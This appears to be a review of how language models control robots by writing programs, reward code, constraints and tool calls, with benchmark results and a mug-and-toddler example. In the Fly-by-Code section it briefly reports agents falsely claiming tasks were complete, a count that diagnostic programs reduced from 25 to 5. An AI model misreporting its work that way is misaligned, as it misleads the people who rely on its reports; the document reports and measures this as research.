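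Across the experiments, the model wrote its own code to process images or measure distances in 96.8% of attempts, and its own code to send movement commands in 95.9%. The 99.0% result shows that the strongest models no longer depend on high-level functions for tasks like these. It doesn't show that Opus 5 would beat the experts under the rules of S4, because the model could look, move and revise its code throughout each attempt, whereas the human programs ran once.

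Weaker models still benefit from ready-made functions. Li, Luo and colleagues report that success on two groups of long tasks fell from 72.5% to 24.0% when they used Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Opus 5. They suggest that ready-made functions make up for ability that a model lacks.

*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) tests this idea more directly with a library of 250 skills. Of these, 133 control the robot, 20 locate objects or suggest grips, and 97 contain written guidance on planning, checking and recovering from mistakes. On 100 tasks, skills selected for each task raised a weaker model's success rate from 11% to 63%. But the strongest model's success rate fell from 92% to 61% in a separate run where it could act only through the skills.

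### The same robots through different interfaces

In every tier of CaP-X, the model controls the robot by writing programs. Berman and colleagues compared a much wider range of interfaces in the study Anthropic published in July 2026. Their models could command the motors directly, write a Python controller, train a neural network as the controller, or instruct a network that someone else had trained. The researchers ran 35 trials for most combinations of model and setting. The simulator paused for the models in the legged-robot tests, so those results show what the models could do if they were much faster.

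Training a network was harder than writing a controller. On simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did worse when they trained their own policy. To train one, a model has to design a reward, set up the practice environment and make several other choices that depend on each other. The exception was a pinball-like game that Berman and colleagues invented so that no model could have seen it before. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent player, even though it did relatively poorly through the other interfaces. A ranking of models based on one interface may therefore not hold for another.

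For the robot arm, direct control meant choosing small movements of the hand. Every model made 200 attempts, five at each of 40 kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, with Claude Mythos Preview the highest. Before failing, newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than older ones did.

The humanoid was harder still. No model ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position, whether by writing code or by training a policy for up to four hours.

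Pretrained policies changed these results greatly. With a gait policy to handle the walking, models could steer a four-legged robot through simple navigation tasks. The best configuration scored 54 out of 100 on eleven tasks. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model lost track of where the robot was. In informal trials with a real robot dog, no model completed a loop of the office corridors.

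Later results for humanoids still rely on learned controllers. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, but a pretrained controller coordinated the body.

In November, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let coding agents choose their own approach in *Embodied First Exam*. In one task, a soccer match, the agent had to control every joint of two humanoids. Some attempts came with a graphics processor, a training library and an example of how to train a policy. Agents with this equipment trained a network to walk in most attempts and won 4 of 20 matches. Agents without it wrote walking code by hand and lost or drew all 20. All four wins came from trained policies, but the two versions of the task differed in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

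In the rest of the exam, the agents controlled the robot directly in 61% of the sampled attempts when the simulation waited for them and they had only the robot's sensors. When the simulation kept running while they reasoned, they used programs in 97% of attempts, since a program can react before the model finishes reasoning. They also favoured programs when they had exact information about the scene, using them in 82% of attempts with full access to the simulator.

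### When a model supervises a learned policy

Berman and colleagues also paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA. At every step, MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On the 40 kitchen tasks, which MolmoAct had already learned, every language model did far better than when it controlled the robot directly, but worse than MolmoAct alone.

The models' interference lowered performance. Mythos Preview, the best of them under direct control, did worse as a supervisor than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often. A supervisor can improve on a policy only if it can tell when the policy is wrong and can propose something better.

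Three new tasks tested this. MolmoAct couldn't complete any of them alone, so a supervisor that accepted all its proposals would fail too. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed it about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, which suggests that they weren't judging its proposals at all. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less. Several models had some success, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. Its willingness to intervene, which had hurt it on familiar tasks, helped here. With only 36 attempts per model, the exact ranking is uncertain.

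Newer evidence suggests that supervision no longer has to cost anything. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 26 tasks with a two-armed mobile robot. Astra could either choose the hand's movements itself or hand over to a learned policy for a limited time:

| Learned policy | Policy alone | Astra alone | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
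| π0.5, a VLA | 41.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| InternW0-Δ, which also predicts how the scene will change | 49.2% | 46.7% | 56.0% |

Each combination did better than either of its parts alone. The tasks and policies differ from those in the Anthropic study, and Astra also had a description of one successful demonstration for each task, so the gap between 46.7% and 5.5% doesn't reflect progress alone. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra also did well under direct control on another benchmark, RoboLab, where it succeeded in 57.1% of attempts, compared with 42.9% for the best learned policy listed.

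The interface between Astra and the policy was still crude. When Astra handed over control, the policy received the instruction for the whole task, not the step it was meant to perform next. Astra often lost the policy's grip when it took back control, so the robot dropped more objects. Astra used the policy for most steps even in tasks where the policy rarely succeeded alone. Yao and colleagues found that neither Astra nor the policy could handle the most precise tasks, where Astra alone succeeded in only 11.3% of attempts.

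### How much of the score belongs to the model

A success rate measures the model together with everything it can call. Suppose the kitchen robot's library contains a function called `store_away_from_children`. A model could move the mug to the right shelf with one line of code, but the programmer who wrote that function would have done the reasoning about toddlers. Conversely, a model may know how high a toddler can reach and still choose the bottom shelf because its interface gives it no way to measure height.

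Scores can therefore make a model look either more or less capable than it is. Berman and colleagues stress the risk of underestimating a model in safety testing. A model that fails when it has to move a robot's joints itself may be quite capable when connected to a good controller, and real robots usually come with one.

One way to separate the model's contribution from that of the functions is to change one and hold the other fixed. Tiers S2 and S3 do this approximately for the functions, and the swap from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 does it for the model. Another way is to supply very little. The interface in *CodeActionBench* (2026), for example, doesn't provide exact object positions, output from specialist vision models or ready-made skills.

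Human programmers use libraries too, which is a good reason not to dismiss a program as evidence of competence just because it calls borrowed functions. An engineer who calls an inverse kinematics solver may never have written one, but we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't understand her own program. The experts in CaP-X used the same functions as the models.

But the reply works better for some functions than for others. An inverse kinematics solver is useful for almost any task and contains no information about where a mug should go. Fu and colleagues contrast this with earlier code-as-policy work, which used functions such as `stack_objs_in_order()`. If the task is to stack objects in order, a model can succeed by matching the words of the request to the function's name. We would learn little from the resulting program about the model, or about an engineer who wrote it the same way.

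Engineers can also replace a library function that doesn't work, and coding agents have started to do the same. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), the agents write the robot tools that they call and revise them after failures. In ELEVATE, a system described by Li, Luo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 can respond to repeated failures by training a new movement skill for a four-legged robot with an arm, using templates that people supplied. Even Opus 5 in the OpenRUA experiments relied on existing controllers to turn its requests into motion.

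For the mug, a fair test would supply general functions that measure heights, find free space and move the hand. The model would then have to connect the toddler to the top shelf in the program it writes.

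## Writing the program

Suppose the kitchen robot has general functions of this kind. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presented such functions to a language model in a prompt that looks like an unfinished Python file.

### From an instruction to running code

The file starts with import lines. In an ordinary program these load functions from elsewhere, but here they mainly show the model which functions it can call. Next come a few example pairs, each consisting of an instruction, written as a comment, and the code that carries it out. The new instruction goes at the end, also as a comment. For the mug, the prompt might look like this:

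```
from kitchen import find_surfaces, surface_height, free_spot
from kitchen import pick_up, place_at, say

# put the book on the desk.
desk = find_surfaces("desk")[0]
pick_up("book")
place_at(free_spot(desk, "book"))

# put the mug on the shelf, because the toddler can reach the table.
```

The most likely continuation of this file is code that implements the last comment. Liang and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and set it to always pick the most probable token.

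The model can infer much of what a function does from its name. Codex inferred from the name `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` that the function returned two opposite corners of a box around an object, although the prompt didn't describe the output. Ambiguous names made the new programs unreliable, as when one example treated a variable called `point` as an array of numbers and another treated it as a geometric object. Bugs in the examples also led to bugs in the output.

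The model may call a function that nobody has written, such as `out_of_reach(shelf, "toddler")`. In Code as Policies this isn't necessarily a mistake. Software parses the program, finds the calls that have no definition, and prompts the model again to write each one. The model might return:

```
# define function: out_of_reach(surface, person).
def out_of_reach(surface, person):
    reach = {"toddler": 0.9, "adult": 2.0}      # metres
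    return surface_height(surface) > reach[person]
```

If this function called another missing one, the software would request that too, and so on until every function had a definition. On 37 robot-themed coding problems, the larger Codex model passed 95% when it could split its code this way and 81% when it wrote everything in one piece. The smaller Codex model improved only from 54% to 57%.

The software checks the program before running it and rejects it if it contains an import statement, a name that starts with two underscores, or a call to `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code. These rules limit what the program can do to the computer, but not where it can move the arm. The software then runs the program with access to the robot's functions and adds the next instruction to the end of the same file, so a person can say "undo that".

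### The mug program

A good program for the parent's request could look like this, with comments that mark where each part comes from:

```
# put the mug on the shelf, because the toddler can reach the table.
shelves = find_surfaces("shelf")                           # goal
safe = [s for s in shelves if out_of_reach(s, "toddler")]  # reason
spots = [free_spot(s, "mug") for s in safe]
spots = [p for p in spots if p is not None]                # skip full shelves

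if spots:
    pick_up("mug")                                         # goal
    place_at(spots[0])                                     # goal
else:
    say("No shelf out of the toddler's reach has room.")   # reason
```

The goal determines which object moves and what kind of place it goes to. The reason adds a filter that keeps the shelf at 150 centimetres and removes the one at 40. The line about full shelves is there because `free_spot` returns nothing when a shelf has no room, not because of the goal or the reason.

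A model could just as easily write this:

```
# put the mug on the shelf, because the toddler can reach the table.
shelf = find_surfaces("shelf")[0]
pick_up("mug")
place_at(free_spot(shelf, "mug"))
```

This is the book program with the nouns changed. It runs without an error and puts the mug on whichever shelf the vision software lists first, which may be within the toddler's reach. The example in the prompt unintentionally makes the model more likely to write this version. Liang and colleagues found that all their models were good at swapping in similar words but had more trouble writing programs longer or more layered than the examples.

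A comment can hide the omission. If the model had written "choose a shelf the toddler can't reach" above `find_surfaces("shelf")[0]`, a hurried reader might approve the program, even though Python ignores comments and would still select the first shelf in the list.

### Numbers for vague words

The parent didn't mention 0.9 metres, so the model has to supply that number, just as it has to choose numbers for words like "faster" and "a bit". In one Code as Policies prompt, the example for moving a bowl "toward the left" shifted it by 0.3. When told to move a block "a bit to the right", Codex wrote 0.1.

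Another program moved a robot to the right at a speed of 0.1 until it saw an apple. The next command was "do it again but faster, to the left, and with a banana". Codex replaced the apple with a banana and changed the speed to −0.2, with the minus sign indicating left. It doubled the speed, though the command did not specify how much faster the robot should move.

In both cases the prompt already contained a number for the model to adjust, and a person who dislikes the result can ask for something slower. The toddler's reach is different because it is a fact about a particular child. If the model uses a typical value that is wrong for that child, the parent may not notice until the child reaches the mug.

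### Results and limits in 2022

Liang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls, with 50 trials per task. They compared it with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in English instead of code. On multi-step tasks where both the instructions and the colours were new, their method succeeded in 80% of trials, the English planner in 64% and CLIPort in none.

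Code helped most with geometry. On 51 questions, such as which block is closest to a bowl or where to place three points on a line, the model got 98% right by writing programs, 58% by reasoning step by step in English, and 35% by answering directly. Code did worse than the English planner when the task was to put blocks in bowls of a different colour, succeeding in 60% of trials compared with 92%.

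The programs could use only what the detectors could describe, and no detector at the time could identify a path as "bumpy". Codex also struggled with commands much more complex than its examples, such as building a house from blocks. The method assumed that every instruction was possible and provided no way to check in advance whether a program was correct.

Some of these limits have since eased. Stronger models can manage without worked examples. They can also write some of their own image-processing code, as they did in the OpenRUA experiments.

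### Code that scores motions

Some movements are hard to write as a list of steps. To make a four-legged robot stand on its hind legs, a program would have to coordinate 12 joints at every moment. It is easier to describe the result: the body is vertical, its centre is about 65 centimetres up, and the front feet are off the ground.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 turn such descriptions into reward code, which gives each possible motion a score. The score is a weighted sum of errors with a minus sign in front:

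R = −(w₁r₁² + w₂r₂² + … ).

Each r measures how far the robot or an object is from one target, and each weight w sets how much that error matters. An optimiser then searches in simulation for the motion with the highest total score. The robot starts that motion, and the optimiser plans again from the new position.

For the mug, suppose the target height is 1.5 metres and the mug should stay level:

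R = −(10 × (height − 1.5)² + 5 × tilt²).

One motion brings the mug to exactly the right height but tilts it by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) and scores −1.25. Another stops ten centimetres too low with a tilt of 0.1 radians and scores −0.15, so the optimiser selects it. If the model sets the weight on tilt to zero, the first motion scores 0 and the second −0.1, so the optimiser selects the first and the tea spills.

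The system wrote the reward in two stages. GPT-4 first filled in an English template with blanks for details such as the height and angle of the body, then converted the description into function calls. Without the template, it often left out part of the task. For "open the drawer", it included a reward term for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle. The reward then stays the same until the drawer moves, so the optimiser has no signal for how to start.

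The 17 test tasks were split between a simulated robot dog and an arm with a many-jointed hand. Some needed interpretation as well as movement. For "It's early in the morning, make the robot head towards the sun", the dog had to face east. Reward code solved 90% of the tasks, while code that called fixed skills solved 50%. However, the fixed-skill code had just three movement functions for each robot. A larger library would probably have narrowed the gap, but someone would have had to write the extra functions.

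Reward code suits movements that people can recognise but can't easily break into steps, such as posing, balancing or pushing. However, the optimiser maximises only the score. In simulation it found manoeuvres that real robots couldn't perform, so Yu and colleagues added a penalty for fast, jerky motion before they used a real arm. Weighted sums also allow trade-offs that a parent may not want, such as a little more spilled tea in return for more accurate placement.

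### Maps of where to go and where not to go

A reason often refers to something the robot should avoid. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request to open the top drawer and watch out for a vase. GPT-4 writes code that locates the drawer handle and the vase, then fills in a three-dimensional grid, 100 cells along each side, with high values near the handle and low values near the vase. A planner then looks for a path that takes the hand through the high-value cells.

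The same method could keep hot tea away from the toddler while the robot carries the mug. The program would give low values to the space around the child. The planner computes a new path from the latest camera data five times a second, so the path would change as the child moved, without any new code.

On five real tasks with ten trials each, VoxPoser succeeded in 88% of trials, while code that called simple movement functions succeeded in 24%. When somebody disturbed the scene, for example by moving the target, the success rates were 70% and 0%. Maps were much less useful for movements that depend on contact. VoxPoser opened a simulated door in only 6.7% of attempts, but it succeeded in 88% after practicing for less than three minutes to learn how the door responded.

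The planner considers only the path of the hand, so the elbow could still hit the vase. It also adds the attractive and repulsive values, with attraction counting double. A path close to the vase therefore gets a worse score but remains possible.

### Constraints

A constraint rules such a path out. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, had a vision model mark numbered points on the objects in a camera image. GPT-4o then wrote short functions that relate those points to one another. A constraint holds when its function returns zero or less. For a level mug, the function could be:

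```
def mug_upright(points):
    rim, base = points[3], points[4]     # centres of the rim and the base
    return np.linalg.norm((rim - base)[:2]) - 0.01
```

When the mug is upright, the centre of the rim is directly above the centre of the base, so the horizontal distance between them is zero. The function allows up to one centimetre, which is a tilt of about six degrees for a mug ten centimetres tall. An upside-down mug would also satisfy the constraint, but the robot couldn't turn the mug over without breaking it on the way.

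ReKep divides a task into stages. Some constraints apply only at the end of a stage, such as having a teapot's spout above the cup. Others apply throughout a stage, such as keeping the teapot upright while the robot carries it. A constraint of the second kind could keep the mug out of the toddler's reach, but only once the robot has lifted it, because the mug begins on a table that the toddler can reach.

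If a constraint stops holding, because someone takes the cup out of the gripper for instance, the robot returns to an earlier stage.

On seven real tasks with ten trials each, the robot succeeded in 44% of trials with constraints that the models generated and in 69% with constraints that people wrote. It poured tea successfully in three trials with the models' constraints and in eight with people's. GPT-4o sometimes referred to the wrong numbered point, and the vision model sometimes failed to mark a point that the task needed. The most common error was losing track of points when something blocked the camera's view.

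Constraints suit tasks where the exact relation between objects matters, or where one condition must hold throughout the task. They require the robot to see the relevant points. VoxPoser succeeded in only 10% of trials on the same seven tasks.

### Joint positions for a described situation

Some requests have no final state for the robot to reach. In *From Text to Motion*, Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami (2023) used GPT-4 to control Alter3, a humanoid robot that has 43 air-powered joints and can gesture but not walk. One test prompt described someone at the cinema realising that they have been eating the next person's popcorn.

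GPT-4 first expanded the original sentence into about ten lines describing the robot's movements: it should mime eating, freeze, turn its head, pull its hand back and cover its mouth. The sentence didn't mention embarrassment, so GPT-4 inferred it. A second prompt listed what each joint does, and GPT-4 turned the description into Python code that sets joints to values from 0 to 255.

Yoshida and colleagues showed videos of nine motions to 107 people, who rated them from 1 to 5. The popcorn scene averaged 3.0. The motions' ratings were middling but significantly higher than those for random movements with made-up labels, so viewers could see some connection to the text.

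In the description for "pretending to be a ghost", the robot floats and flutters at times, but mostly it looks terrified, as if it had seen a ghost. GPT-4 seems to have confused playing a ghost with meeting one. Viewers gave the result 3.1, and this confusion can't be seen from the scores alone.

Alter3 can't observe its own movements, so a person has to tell it to raise an arm higher, and it can then save the corrected code. Setting joints directly works for gestures because a rough pose is enough and because a humanoid's joints correspond to body parts that people often write about. It would work poorly for grasping a mug, where the hand has to be within about a centimetre of the right place.

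### Code for contact and precise fitting

GenCHiP gives a program some control over force by letting it set how stiffly the arm holds its position. The arm then behaves like a spring. When it presses on a surface and has stopped moving, the force is

F = k × (x_target − x),

where k is the stiffness and the bracket is the distance between where the program sent the hand and where the surface stopped it. If the target is two centimetres below a tabletop, a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre gives a push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. A stiffness of 5,000 gives 100 newtons, which could damage the part.

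The program can also end a movement when the force passes a limit. It can lower the peg until it feels the surface, slide it around until it drops, and then push, so it doesn't need the exact position of the hole. Burns, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *GenCHiP*, tested GPT-4 with a real arm and chose the best of five programs for each task. These are success rates over ten trials:

| Task | Positions only | Preset stiffness | Program sets stiffness and force limits |
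|---|---|---|---|
| Round peg | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Star-shaped peg | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| Half-pipe peg | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Routing a cable | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Inserting a connector | 0% | 20% | 90% |

For the pegs, most of the improvement came from using an arm that yields at all. The choice of values mattered more for the cable and the connector. Without examples, GPT-4 failed every trial of both tasks, partly because it couldn't guess a suitable force. The half-pipe program turned the peg in only one direction as it searched, so it always worked from one starting orientation and never from the other.

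Newer models have done better on at least some precise tasks, as Opus 5 did on peg insertion in the OpenRUA experiments. But GPT-6 Astra failed at precise work under direct control in Yao and colleagues' tests, so the problem isn't solved in general.

### Training on people's corrections

A person who watches the robot can usually say what is wrong even if they can't read the code. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) used such comments as training data. In the study, 35 people who weren't engineers taught simulated robots by typing messages. After each message, Google's PaLM 2 wrote new reward code, and the person watched the result and commented on it. The person also decided whether the robot had succeeded.

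The researchers trained two versions of the model on 299 successful sessions and reworded copies of them. The first version learned to predict the code that eventually worked directly from the first instruction. The second learned to predict the rest of the conversation, including what the person would say next. In use, the second version generated eight possible continuations, picked the one that reached success in the fewest messages, and ran the first piece of code from it.

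| Tasks not used in training | Success on the first message | Success overall |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 without the training | 17.5% | 39.4% |
| Trained to write the final code | 41.7% | 59.4% |
| Trained to predict the conversation | 34.8% | 66.3% |

The version that predicted the conversation did worse at first but made better use of corrections. Its successful sessions took 1.9 messages on average, down from 2.4. Its success rate also rose by 31.5 percentage points on two robots not used in training. People didn't know which version they were teaching, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the difference.

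Fu and colleagues later trained the small Qwen model without people judging the results, because a simulator can check whether one cube is on top of another. For the mug, a simulator would reward the bottom shelf unless its check accounted for the toddler, even though a parent would object immediately.

### Common mistakes and how they show

| Mistake | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | The program calls `lock_cupboard()`, which doesn't exist | Python stops at that line, perhaps with the mug already in the gripper |
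| Missing or wrong input | `place_at` receives no position | An error message, usually at that line |
| Wrong axis or direction | The program sets Alter3's head to 255 to look up | The head goes down |
| Wrong unit | `surface_height` returns centimetres, but the program expects metres | No error; both shelves count as out of reach |
| Missing check | The program assumes that the shelf has room | It works until the shelf is full |
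| Missing step | The reward for turning on a tap doesn't bring the hand to the handle | The program finishes, and the tap stays off |

Invented functions are the easiest errors to catch. Code as Policies checks for them before the program runs, and Yu and colleagues' prompts forbid them. But a rule in the prompt isn't always enough. GPT-4 kept writing code to read force values that GenCHiP's interface didn't provide. Burns and colleagues found that an explicit rule helped somewhat, and that asking the model to write the plan in pseudocode first helped more.

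Directions are easy to get wrong because a robot's conventions can be inconsistent. On Alter3, the value 255 points the eyes up but the head down. Liang and colleagues recommend fixing missing inputs and wrong types by adding an example of correct use to the prompt. An example can also show which direction a value means.

The unit mistake is harder to find. The mug program would still contain the line that filters out shelves within the toddler's reach, so a reader would see that the model had used the reason. But the program would get 40 as the height of the bottom shelf, compare it with 0.9, and could put the mug there. Printing the measured heights during a test run would reveal the problem.

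## Running the program and revising it

A coding agent can make that check itself. It runs the program, reads the printed heights, notices that a shelf 40 metres up makes no sense, and corrects the unit. A program that crashes on a laptop usually does no damage, but a robot's program can crash while the robot is holding the mug in the air. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) describes an interface in which variables and logs carry over from one program to the next, but an error doesn't undo the robot's earlier motions. The next program therefore has to start with the mug wherever the last one left it.

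### A slow loop and a fast one

In each loop, the robot executes the program, and the agent observes the result through printed output, error messages, camera images or sensor readings. The agent then diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the code.

Even the observation can mislead an agent about why a task failed. If a mug hasn't moved, the motion planner may have rejected a shelf that is out of range, or the arm may have followed its command exactly but closed its fingers beside the handle. The interface in *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate robots, returns both the errors and the number of completed steps so that an agent can distinguish these cases.

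A program can also contain a faster loop of its own. In one example from Chu and colleagues, the program reads the position of the gripper, calculates how far it is from the target, and sets a speed in proportion to the distance:

v = k × (p_target − p_hand).

If k is 2 per second and the hand is 4 centimetres away, the hand moves at 8 centimetres per second. At 2 centimetres away, it has slowed to 4 centimetres per second. The program makes these corrections without calling the model.

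The fast loop can't repair a mistake in the code. A program that closes the gripper too early will do so even with perfect sensor readings. *VLCP* (2026) therefore uses both loops. The program reacts to new readings at every step, and at regular intervals a model processes a new view of the scene and rewrites the program.

### A failed grasp

Fu and colleagues describe simulated trials in which a robot arm had to pick up a red cube. The first program closed the gripper and raised it, but the cube stayed on the table. Python reported no error, because every line had run.

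In the next turn, the model wrote a program that first measured the height of the cube. In condensed form, with simpler function names, it looked like this:

```
mask = find("red cube", image)
lifted = False                     # also if the cube isn't found
if mask is not None:
    height = mean_height(mask, depth, camera)
    print("height:", height)
    lifted = height > 0.15         # metres

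if not lifted:
    open_gripper()
    move_to_home()                 # out of the camera's view
    grasp_and_lift("red cube")     # takes a new picture first
    print("Retry finished.")
```

The model assumed that the table was at height zero and the cube was about 5 centimetres tall. If the average height of the cube's visible points was more than 15 centimetres, the program treated the cube as held by the gripper. Otherwise, it moved the arm out of the way, took a new picture and planned another grasp.

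This recovery is sensible, but it could make the robot drop a cube that it had picked up correctly. When the vision model can't find the cube, the program treats the grasp as failed and opens the gripper, but the gripper may be hiding the cube it is holding. That mistake would matter if the robot were holding a mug of tea. The program also doesn't measure the height again after the second grasp, so the agent needs another turn to learn whether that grasp worked.

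The model tried again without finding out why the first grasp had failed. Retrying is often enough if the cause was bad luck. In another trial, where the arm had to re-stack two cubes, the model could diagnose the problem from the printed numbers. According to the log, the red cube was about 70 centimetres from the robot's base, but the suggested grasp was only about 10 centimetres from the base. The model concluded that the grasp was wrong and added a rule that if a suggested grasp is within 20 centimetres of the base, the robot should use the cube's position instead and grip the cube from above.

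That rule covers only the failure that had just happened. When Fu and colleagues had several models draft the code and another combine the drafts, the first program already tended to include such fallbacks.

### Text, images and a pointer

CaP-X has four tiers in which a model can revise its work. The simulator isn't reset between turns, so a cube that falls over stays where it fell.

| Tier | Functions | What the model receives after each turn |
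|---|---|---|
| M1 | High-level | Printed output and error messages |
| M2 | High-level | The same, plus the current camera image |
| M3 | High-level | Printed output, error messages and a written description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | The same as in M3 |

Most models succeeded more often when they could revise their programs using printed output and error messages than when they had a single attempt. In M1, the better agents added their own print statements and used measurements to check the result, for example comparing the heights of two cubes to confirm that one was on top of the other.

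Adding the camera image lowered success. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because training data rarely includes code and pictures of a robot's work together. In M3, a separate vision-language model used the images to describe the changes in words, and this gave the best results of the three high-level tiers. With the same descriptions but only low-level functions (M4), Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as in M3, and better than with high-level functions and a single attempt.

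The gain in M3 may come from having a second model check the result, rather than from words as such. The second model was given the task, compared the pictures from before and after, and reported whether the task was complete. In M2, the coding model had to do all of this while writing the program.

Berman and colleagues tested the substitution more directly in July 2026. They replaced the camera images with descriptions by Gemini 3.1, the best of their models at answering questions about images. Older Claude models did better with the text, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, and Gemini's performance fell further. The stronger models were evidently getting details from the images that the descriptions left out. CaP-X used different tasks and interfaces, but it also tested older models, so its advice to turn images into text may already be out of date for the best models.

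Stronger models still benefited from exact measurements. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor, a small red X on the gripper camera's image. The model could move the X and ask which object was under it and how far away that object was. On ten kitchen tasks with five attempts each, the cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's successes from 3 (6%) to 16 (32%). A depth map made little difference, because the model had to find the distance it needed among thousands of values instead of getting it directly.

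For walking robots, the most useful aid was a compass giving the robot's heading in degrees, which helped every model configuration tested. A camera behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

Visual aids could also mislead the model. On a real robot dog, Opus 4.6 used a crosshair in the centre of the picture to notice that the robot was walking down a corridor at an angle. In another run, it decided that a small trash can was out of the way because it appeared left of the crosshair. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

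### Going back to look

Feedback can't help if the camera was pointing the wrong way. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Fly-by-Code*, using a flying robot with an arm. The robot carries its own camera and often can't see where an object has landed. After each attempt, their agent could write a second program only to find out what had happened.

In one trial, the task program reported placing one tool in a basket and another on a shelf. The diagnostic program flew the camera to both places and also checked the floor, where it found the tools. In another trial, the robot had to carry bottles in baskets without knowing its weight limit. The agent tried to lift a 1.2-kilogram basket, but the robot rejected it, so the agent regrouped the bottles into loads of at most 1.1 kilograms.

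Claude Opus 5 made 60 attempts under each condition, spread over six simulated tasks, with up to ten revisions per attempt:

| Feedback after each run | Final success |
|---|---|
| Logs and final camera images | 31.7% |
| The same, plus a record of each function call and images from along the way | 48.3% |
| Logs and final images, plus a diagnostic program | 75.0% |

False claims of completion also fell, from 25 to 5. Just giving agents more data was less effective. On a cabinet-opening task, agents with all the raw video and logs succeeded in 20% to 50% of attempts, at most half their success rate with diagnostic programs.

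The diagnosis takes extra time, and Lee and colleagues ran it only in simulation, where they could reset the scene afterwards. A real robot testing how far a full mug can tilt could spill the drink. But the finished programs worked on a real flying robot without code changes, completing the two-tool task in four of five trials and the cabinet task in three of five.

For tasks that depend on touch, a force recording can be more informative than a picture. *FORCA* (2026) describes a robot that peeled a cucumber and left strips of skin behind. The strips matched the moments when the recorded force showed that the blade had lost contact. The agent changed the program so that the blade waited for contact before moving on.

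### Deciding beforehand or after each motion

An agent can write one program for the whole task or decide what to do next after every motion. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* compares these approaches using URAI, a system from September 2026 that divides the work between two agents.

The programming agent, usually Claude Fable 5.1, writes and tests the robot's tools before the evaluation starts. One tool approaches an object, picks it up, puts it somewhere else and retreats. The execution agent looks at the camera images, chooses a tool and supplies its inputs, such as the pixel where the gripper should close. The tool then runs without calling a model, and the execution agent looks at new images before choosing the next tool.

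Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each used the same tools in two ways. In one condition, they inspected the scene, tried dry runs, and wrote a program that could branch depending on what the tools returned. The program then ran without the model. In the other, they chose each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one. The five simulated tasks were pouring a liquid, pouring balls, folding clothes, swapping blocks and stacking blocks.

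| | Program written beforehand | Decision after each call |
|---|---|---|
| Success, both agents together | 12 of 50 (24%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, average per attempt | 7.0 minutes, 4,600 tokens | 9.4 minutes, 4,700 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5, average per attempt | 15.1 minutes, 38,000 tokens | 13.4 minutes, 20,000 tokens |

Each agent made only five attempts per task, so one extra success raises its rate on that task by 20 percentage points. The overall difference is more reliable because both methods started from the same scenes. In 17 of the 50 pairs, only the agent that kept deciding succeeded, and in one pair only the program did. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 experiments. Swapping blocks accounted for much of the difference, but without that task the agent that kept deciding still led by 19 successes to 11, out of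 40 attempts each.

Opus 5.5 used almost twice as many tokens when it tried to plan for everything in advance as when it decided what to do after each call. Astra took about a third longer when it decided after each call, but it succeeded more than twice as often.

The tools also raised the success rate of four execution agents to 53%, from 18% when the agents controlled the fingertips directly. Three of the four finished 1.3 to 1.5 times faster, though these times leave out the work of writing the tools, which the researchers didn't measure. Even after a person guided seven revisions of the tool for folding clothes, the agents folded the garment in only 3 of 20 attempts. A person who chose the pixels for the same tool succeeded in 4 of 5. The agents' main difficulty was deciding where to pinch the cloth, which better code for the motion doesn't solve.

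An earlier comparison found a much smaller difference. In *ALRM*, Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues (2026) had models carry out each step of a task either with a short program or with one tool call at a time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 92.6% with programs and 93.5% with tool calls, but took 33 seconds with programs and 83 with tool calls. GPT-5 did better with programs, scoring 90.7% against 85.2%. In these tests, though, every correctly formatted movement counted as successful, so the models gained little from checking the scene again after a movement. Other language models judged the results.

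### How far practice helps

A program written beforehand is a first attempt, and newer models have improved less on first attempts than on later ones. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, models balanced a pendulum or played the invented pinball-like game several times in a row. The models' first attempts were about equally good on average, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did better than the others on later attempts because they changed their approach after a failure. Mythos Preview was an exception, with many good first attempts at the pendulum.

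Most of this learning depends on recent events. When Berman and colleagues cut the record during kitchen tasks to the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved.

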